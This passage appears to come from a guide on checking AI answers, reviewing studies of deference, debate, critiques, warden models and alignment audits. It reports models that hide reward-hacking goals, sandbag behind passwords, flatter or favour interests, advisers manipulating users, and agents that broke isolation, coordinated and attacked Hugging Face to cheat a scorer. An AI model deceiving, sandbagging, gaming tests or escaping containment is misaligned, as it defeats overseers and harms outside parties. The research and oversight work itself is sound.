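Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims around it. This could easily happen with one of the study's questions, which asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. The model chose the first, on the grounds that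 *krixa* means "scream".

In its list of research questions for this answer, the model suggested looking up both words, which could settle the matter. It also suggested checking that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I", but those words appear in both options. Someone who confirmed their meaning would see that the model was right about something and might trust it more, without learning anything about which option was better.

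Confirmation bias may explain this result, but the sources may also have been misleading enough to draw an open-minded person towards the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare participants with a large group who did the same research without knowing the model's view. Either way, the result suggests that an evaluator can't rely on a longer search to expose a wrong answer.

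### Showing people the model's two best guesses

A more recent study used a stronger model and focused on the answers it was least confident in. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity, cases where people and a model do better together than either does alone. They assembled 1,886 questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception, and gave them to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people without specialist training.

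On the questions used for the main comparison, the model scored 69% and a majority vote of the participants scored 50%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using confidence levels to choose between the human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions used to test this, individual accuracy rose from 28% without help to 38%, about the same as the model alone. The table separates the questions by whether the model's answer was right.

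| | People alone | People shown the model's top two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (not significant) |

Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the model too heavily, gaining from its correct answers but seldom catching its mistakes. The adoption figures support this conclusion, but the accuracy gains are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. Only one of the two gains was statistically significant, but the 12-point difference between them is within the margin of error of about 14 points implied by the published confidence intervals. The assistance also did not make people less accurate where the model was wrong.

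The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. They did harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people relied on the suggestion instead of working through the steps as they otherwise would have. Participants also tended to focus on the first of the two answers and overlook the second, even when the second was correct.

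Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each question into subtasks and pass those it was unsure of to people. This helped with factual questions that needed a web search, but every attempt on the deception questions failed. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the person answering them had no chance to notice.

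This study shows how people respond to a model's answer on questions where the model is most likely to need correcting. Participants saw the suggestions once and could not ask follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show what several rounds would have achieved.

### Choosing how to question a model

The easiest precaution is for the evaluator to write down her own answer and her confidence in it before she sees the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI presented its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded their own estimates first, and in the second study they still became more confident in wrong answers. A written estimate doesn't prevent deference, but it lets the evaluator see how much her answer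 and confidence have changed and ask herself what evidence changed them.

She should ask the model for the facts she needs before she asks for its conclusion, and start a new conversation for each question she wants to compare. She should lower her confidence sharply if the replies contradict each other and raise it only a little if they agree. Where she can, she should ask for something she can look up, such as a quotation or a named source, and then look it up.

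She can skip any search whose result would be the same if the rival answer were correct, as with the opening words of the Lojban sentence. It also makes sense to spend some of her time looking for support for the answer the model rejected.

She can't rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers need this treatment. Across the hardest questions in Xu and colleagues' study, it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but on the deception questions it did no better than chance. Her own knowledge may be a better guide, because her time is best spent on the kinds of errors she is good at noticing. In one set of the deception questions, people caught an AI that was steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links.

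Finally, an organisation that pays people to question a model should compare their verdicts with the results of accepting every answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants' scores looked good compared with their own unaided scores but poor compared with the model's. An evaluator who accepts an answer but can't name any evidence for it apart from the model's own replies should note that she deferred, so that nobody later counts her verdict as an independent check.

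## Adding critiques and opposing arguments

An evaluator who questions a single model has to find the flaws herself. The pharmacist knew to check the trials' exclusion criteria, but a second source could have pointed them out to someone who didn't know to look. Anyone could then have confirmed the problem in a minute, without knowing pharmacology or trusting the source.

A second source is most useful when it directs the evaluator to something she can check but wouldn't have thought to check. It can also be mistaken or dishonest, so it matters who chooses what she sees.

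| Form | Who chooses what the evaluator sees | What a dishonest participant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | The critic chooses which faults to list | Invent faults in a sound answer, or list trivial faults and omit the serious one |
| Arguments for both answers | Each side chooses its own evidence, once | Make a false claim that nobody gets to rebut |
| Live debate | Each side chooses its evidence and can respond to the other's | Quote out of context, or make an argument too tangled to refute |
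| A third model that warns the evaluator | The adviser leads the conversation, and the third model decides when to interrupt | The adviser could hide its aim from both; the third model could warn against good advice or ignore bad advice |

### Written critiques

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people reviewing summaries notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

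CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Its developers described a trade-off in which a critic that lists more problems catches more real ones but also invents more. Even a fairly good critic can produce mostly false alarms if most answers are sound. Suppose one answer in ten is faulty, and a critic objects to 80% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would object to 80 faulty ones and 180 sound ones, so an evaluator who rejected every answer it objected to would discard more than two sound answers for each faulty one.

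She therefore has to check the objections, which is much easier if each one cites a specific line of code or passage. If this critic raises no objections, the chance that the answer is faulty falls from 10% to about 3%. But that depends on the critic trying to find faults. A dishonest critic could keep quiet about them, and a copy of the model that wrote the answer may miss the same faults the model did.

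### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out what the other side left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps, using people as stand-ins for future AI debaters. They recruited 19 people at New York University, most from its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges (these studies' term for evaluators). The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, and were about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Only the debaters could read the story.

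Each debater defended one of two answers. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were unaltered. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the researchers randomly assigned a single expert the right or wrong answer to defend and allowed twice as much text per turn.

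Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant. The researchers also added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so somewhat different people took part in each.

The judge's mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence.

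Debates failed for other reasons. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could reply. Michael and colleagues suggest that making judges wait for another round in either of these last two cases would be an easy fix.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the advantage of debate disappeared, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly and was even worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

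In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got models to argue better. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. As before, the stories came from QuALITY and the judges saw only arguments and verified quotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
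|---|---|---|
| Without help | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who read a finished transcript. The debaters' exchange seems to matter more than the judge's questions, at least when judges know nothing about the story.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If that pattern holds for more capable models, the case for having an opponent will get stronger as models improve.

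These results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The judge would then have two consistent versions and no way to choose between them.

### Why consultancy looks weak

In both trials, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case for RLHF, in which raters can't tell true outputs from false ones. The even split also gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds. But most models are right far more than half the time on the questions people give them, so consultancy's score in these trials doesn't show how well it would work in practice.

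Let c be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then:

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × r

In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, consultants argued for the correct answer 50% of the time (c), judges rejected wrong answers 60% of the time (r), and overall accuracy was 74%. Judges must therefore have accepted correct answers about 88% of the time (a). If consultants had been right 84% of the time, the same judges would have scored 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.60, or 84%. Consultancy would then have matched debate, even though the judges were no better at catching errors and could have scored the same 84% by accepting every answer.

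In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend. He argued that this can work even if the model may be scheming, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent takes the other side. The study used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as consultant and debater, and equal or weaker models as judges, on questions from nine data sets. Gemini chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a source text, 84% of text questions without a source and 71% of questions with images.

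In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when Gemini had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Overall, open debate was no more accurate than open consultancy, and for weaker judges it was often less accurate.

Overall accuracy can hide what matters most, so this result may be better for debate than it sounds. The made-up figures below are for a model that is right 84% of the time.

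| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| Open debate | 80% | 45% | 76% | 90% |

The accuracies are almost equal, but an answer approved after consultancy is no more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, which were already right 84% of the time. Debate cuts the error rate among approved answers from 16% to 10%, but the evaluator also rejects twice as many right answers.

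One commenter on the forum post about *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. That seems right. Open consultancy may suit an evaluator who is confident the model knows the answer and doubts only that it will tell her. If the model may be wrong, she needs someone to argue against it.

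Judges may also find it harder to spot a mistake the model believes than one it was assigned to defend. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue better for positions that match their own beliefs. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant had chosen than wrong answers it had been assigned. But they suspect this is because the questions a model gets wrong by itself tend to be harder.

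### Debates without a text to quote

When Kenton and colleagues assigned the answers at random, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate compared much less favorably with a judge model that answered the question alone. It helped most judges when the debaters had a source text that the judge lacked, though even weak judges did better if they could read the text themselves. On questions without a source, debate brought little or no gain. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

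Kenton and colleagues suspected that models might be poor stand-ins for human judges, because developers train them to answer questions, not to judge debates. Two later trials used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes one in which people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. The fall after a consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views, from 63% to 56%.

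*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 participants across five conditions. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

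The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen even if people had just guessed again. The final scores are a fairer comparison, but the nine-point gap between them could easily be chance, since the percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing.

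It is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' trial. The trials differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Khan's judges could rely on verified quotations, while Carro's had only the debaters' word. If the debaters claim different facts about supersonic aircraft and the judge can't look anything up, she can only choose the account that sounds more plausible.

Combining several judges' votes helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each person's vote by their confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65% after the debates. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards brought no further improvement. Confidence was also a useful indicator of accuracy. Judgements with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

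Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Unlike the human participants, these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve. Still, an organisation that plans to use debate with human judges should test it with them.

### Showing arguments or evidence once

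It would take less work to skip the exchange and show the evaluator one argument for each answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read such arguments before questioning the model did only slightly better than people who didn't. Jain and colleagues tested the idea on a realistic task at Google DeepMind. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker was more accurate than the raters overall, so the researchers focused on the 280 sentences it rated with the least confidence, where people were more accurate.

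They tried nine kinds of help, each with a different group of raters. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings for some of these kinds of help, split by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 62 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79 | 64 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86 | Significantly worse than no help |
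| One report arguing for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk with critiques, where a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Opposing reports removed this over-reliance but also removed the benefit, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. Quoted evidence was the only help that significantly raised accuracy overall. The fact-checker could not alter the wording of the quotations, but it chose them, so a dishonest fact-checker could have left out any that contradicted it.

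The advantage of evidence may not be large. Nine kinds of help were compared, and even if none of them worked, the best would look this good by luck about one time in five. Using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise a majority vote of raters with evidence, gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for raters without help. But the raters with evidence worked later, when many had more practice. In a third round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer improved their ratings, and showing them the full report with the verdict and its confidence made their ratings worse.

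In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that showing raters arguments for several answers can lower their accuracy when one model writes all the arguments. They had a Claude Sonnet model list up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. To discourage raters from following the model's top candidate, they shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence. Even so, on questions that Sonnet got wrong when asked separately, the majority answer of three raters was right 21% of the time with the list and 37% without it. When the top candidate was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters rarely chose the right one (11% of the time in one data set about deception).

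This comparison was observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. Part of the drop also came from a factual task where the assistant couldn't search the web but the version of Sonnet used for comparison could. Still, the result fits what Xu and colleagues saw when they showed people a model's two best guesses. A list of alternatives lacks an opponent who tries to show that the favourite is wrong.

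### A model that watches the conversation

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows she is judging a disputed answer. In ordinary use, people ask a model for advice and may not suspect that it has an aim of its own. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads the conversation as it happens and can privately warn the user. The warden can't see the first model's hidden reasoning or block its messages.

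In the experiment, 120 people made decisions with an AI adviser in four situations: hiring someone, choosing an investment, picking a business strategy and giving a coding agent access to files. In half the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate. The warden, a weaker model than the adviser, reduced the adviser's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and was not statistically significant there.

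The warden also raised false alarms. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes flagged a normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. When the adviser was honest, users with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the adviser recommended than users without one.

Whether this price is worth paying depends on how common manipulation is. Let s be the share of conversations in which the adviser is manipulative. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 of those conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 of the rest. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, it breaks even when:

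35 × s = 8.6 × (1 − s)

This gives a break-even point of s ≈ 20%. Half the advisers in the experiment were manipulative, but few real services would have close to 20%, so a warden that watched every conversation might do more harm than good. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful as ignoring good advice, the break-even point falls to about 2%.

False alarms may do less harm than this calculation implies. In the file-access task, users who refused an honest request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the specific files the agent needed, which is arguably a better decision than granting it. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the warnings themselves, since just knowing that a warden was watching may have made people more careful.

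### Which form to use

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator can check.

- If she has time to read the source text, she should read it. An assistant can help by finding relevant passages, preferably without giving a verdict.
- If a source exists but she can't read it, because it is too long or confidential, a debate with verified quotations is the best-supported option. She should allow at least one reply after any claim that changes her mind.
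- If she can check individual parts of an answer but doesn't know where to look, a critique is cheaper than a debate. She should ignore any objection that doesn't point to something she can check.
- If there is nothing to quote or look up, a debate is weak evidence. It helps to have several people judge it independently and to weight their votes by confidence.
- If an adviser might gain from her decision, a warden makes sense for the few decisions where manipulation would be costly, such as granting access to private files.

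## Testing hypotheses about how a system behaves

The pharmacist suspects that the system tends to cite trials that excluded the relevant patients. Critiques and debates each concern a single answer, so she has to test the system itself to find out whether she is right.

### From a suspicion to a test

A testable hypothesis names a condition, a behaviour and a comparison. "The system is careless with evidence" is too vague to test, but it can be narrowed to "the system more often cites trials that excluded the relevant patients when given a folder of papers with few trials on those patients than when given a folder with many." If the system cites such trials equally often with both folders, the hypothesis is wrong.

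She then writes matched pairs of prompts that are identical except for the condition. For each of 40 drugs, she asks for a dose recommendation in two separate conversations and attaches a folder of ten papers to each. Six of the ten trials in the full folder enrolled patients with reduced kidney function, compared with one in the sparse folder. She keeps the papers similar in length and format so that nothing else explains a difference. A colleague who doesn't know which folder the system received checks each report for wrong citations.

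Suppose that in 27 of the 40 pairs, the system makes the mistake with both folders or with neither, so these pairs can't show a difference. In the other 13, it makes the mistake only with the sparse folder 11 times and only with the full folder twice. If the folder made no difference, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 2.2% of the time. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, so she can count this as a finding.

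She could still have the wrong explanation. The trial that spoiled the original report was also the largest, so perhaps the system always cites the largest trial, whoever took part in it. In the sparse folders, nine trials in ten excluded the relevant patients, so the largest was usually one of those. More pairs of the original kind would therefore keep supporting her hypothesis even if it were wrong. She needs to test sparse folders whose largest trial enrolled these patients and full folders whose largest trial didn't, because the two explanations predict different results there. If the mistakes follow the largest trial, she should drop her hypothesis and adopt the other one.

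She built the new hypothesis to fit results she already had, so those results can't confirm it. She has to test it on drugs she hasn't used yet.

### Where hypotheses come from

The pharmacist had a suspicion to start from, but many evaluators don't know what to look for. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) studied people who used one language model to generate tests for another. The researchers extended an existing tool in which an assistant model proposes tests similar to the user's own, the user marks each result as a pass or a fail, and the assistant adapts its next suggestions. Their version, AdaTest++, lets users request tests in plain language and shows a tree of topics with the passes and failures in each. It also adds a "Not Sure" option, because people's idea of a correct result often changes as they see more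 cases.

The researchers first watched six experts on algorithmic harm audit a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The experts drew on what they knew about language models. One recalled that models had struggled with negation, and another asked for sarcastic film reviews. When clearly positive and clearly negative sentences produced no failures, one expert switched to slightly positive ones.

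Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into templates for less experienced users. Industry practitioners then used the tool on two commercial systems, GPT-3 and Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier, and found failures on 26 topics. So people can find varied failures with such a tool, but the results don't measure how often the systems fail in ordinary use, because the tool steers its users towards failures.

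Users also decide which of the suggested tests are valid. If they decide after seeing the result, they can dismiss a test that contradicts their hypothesis as badly worded and keep an equally clumsy one that supports it. Judging a test's validity before running it is safer.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, describe a system for people who write the instructions for an AI application. When a user marks an output as wrong, she gives a short reason, and the system generates similar cases so that she can see whether the reason applies beyond the first example. Every case she labels joins a growing test set, which she uses to compare outputs before and after each change to her instructions. In a study with 16 people, participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this system than with a baseline tool. The test set can reveal that a fix has broken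 something else. But users revise their instructions with these cases in view, so they still need new cases to find out whether the instructions work in general.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates the whole loop for the related problem of working out what activates a feature inside a model (a pattern of internal activity that seems to track some concept). Its agent keeps several competing explanations. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, then revises the explanation where it failed. One feature was first labeled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After the agent's revisions, the best explanation was informal French in discussions of technical problems.

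When Claude 4 Sonnet ran the loop, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 83% of features, compared with 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for GPT-4o mini. These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would rank first 80% of the time.

### How much the numbers can support

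The same problem arises whenever an evaluator tries several hypotheses and reports the best one. Suppose she tests 20 suspected effects, none of them real, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The pharmacist's 2.2% result would therefore be unremarkable if it were the best of 20. She should record every hypothesis she tests, including those she abandons, so that readers can judge how surprising the best result is.

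One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.25% for each of 20 tests, the chance of any false finding falls back to about 5%, though she will miss more of the weaker real effects. Another is to take the few hypotheses that passed and retest them on fresh prompts. An effect that isn't real passes two independent 5% tests 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so retesting gives the same protection. If she adjusts a hypothesis after the second test, she needs a third set of prompts.

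A test that finds no failures may still have missed rare ones. Suppose she tries 200 fresh prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)²⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 1.5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this limit.) A service that answers a million such requests a day could still fail about 15,000 times a day.

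This limit applies only to prompts of the kind she tested. If she made the 200 prompts by rewording ten scenarios 20 times each, and the rewordings never change the result, she has in effect tested ten prompts and the limit is 26%. If whoever marks the results misses 30% of failures, the limit rises from 1.5% to about 2.1%. If the behaviour needs a trigger that none of her prompts contained, she has learned nothing about it. The limit also describes a rate across many outputs, so accepting a single claim needs its own stopping rule.

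### Searching for behaviour that someone planted

Researchers test whether auditors can discover a hidden behaviour by planting one in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

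People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This is a modest result for many agents, because if attempts were independent, at least one in a group of four would succeed 43% of the time. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to pick out the right answer.

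Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of targets. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

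| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
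| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques gave no added benefit until a second model supplied varied prompts. Without those prompts, the agent often didn't use the techniques or used them badly. For instance, when it could choose the first words of a model's reply, it often chose words that model would probably have written anyway.

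For one of the planted behaviours, the agent used a tool to find a hypothesis, then tested it by ordinary questioning. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

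Some tools misled the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models that an agent had adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Average success across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know which group the model resembled.

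Every target in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so these figures can't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did measure false accusations. Sandbagging means hiding one's real capabilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

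A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In a further 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

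After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to.

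The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether examining a model's internal activity helps. In AuditBench, tools for doing this never did as well as the best prompting. In the sandbagging game, measurements of internal activity were more informative than transcripts, although the harmless models' double negatives caused false alarms. The difference probably comes from the behaviours being investigated. Flattery or favouritism shows up in a model's replies once someone asks the right question, but a model that imitates a weaker one gives replies that look like honest mistakes.

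Anthropic also blind-tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. A human auditor and an AI agent had to pick out three sabotaging models from a group that included two harmless ones. The sabotaging models did not try to hide, so the test covers only the basic case.

### A plan to automate the tests

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train an assistant that would turn questions about another model into tests. A user might ask when the other model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. The assistant would write a short program that changes something about that model and measures the effect, then search for situations that give a positive result. A person could rerun the program to check the result.

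In Steinhardt's example, the program generates 20 tasks of a given type and runs each one with and without a label that marks it as a safety evaluation. Another model rates the replies from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the task type counts as a case of sandbagging.

The assistant would learn by predicting the outputs of a very large number of such programs. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running a program shows its output. The recorded output would be correct, but the program may not measure what the user wanted to know. In the example, the label may change the replies simply because it is an unfamiliar line of text. Matched prompts would control for this by putting a neutral label of the same length on the other copy of each task.

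Searching through many types of task also brings back the problem of multiple tests. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the two sets are independent, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings has a standard error of 2.5 × √(2 ÷ 20), or 0.79 points, and a gap above 1.5 will appear by chance about 3% of the time. Searching 100 types of task would therefore produce about three false positives, so the assistant would have to retest each positive result on new tasks.

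Transluce published the plan in July 2026 along with a series of trial stages, and Steinhardt expects many details to change. He presents his central claim, that any well-defined oversight question can take this form, as a working hypothesis.

### Investigating an incident with partial access

After an incident, investigators may have to work from records instead of testing the system with inputs they choose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning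 and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report.

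At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would make joining the attack look normal even if many other agents had not joined. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete these were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

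The investigators compared several explanations of why agents joined. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the program that scored their test, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Most agents had several motives, so the counts aren't enough to tell which one mattered most. An AI analyst that picked a main motive for each agent chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. METR thinks the scorer was probably the main attraction, but notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had checked the classifications in detail.

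METR also thinks the test contributed. The test's developers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Researchers could test this explanation with matched prompts, by giving the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of a task and comparing how often it tries to cheat. The investigators couldn't do this because they lacked access to the model. The transcripts are a poor substitute because OpenAI had selected ones that showed contact with the message board or signs of the intrusion, which left out most of the agents that showed neither.

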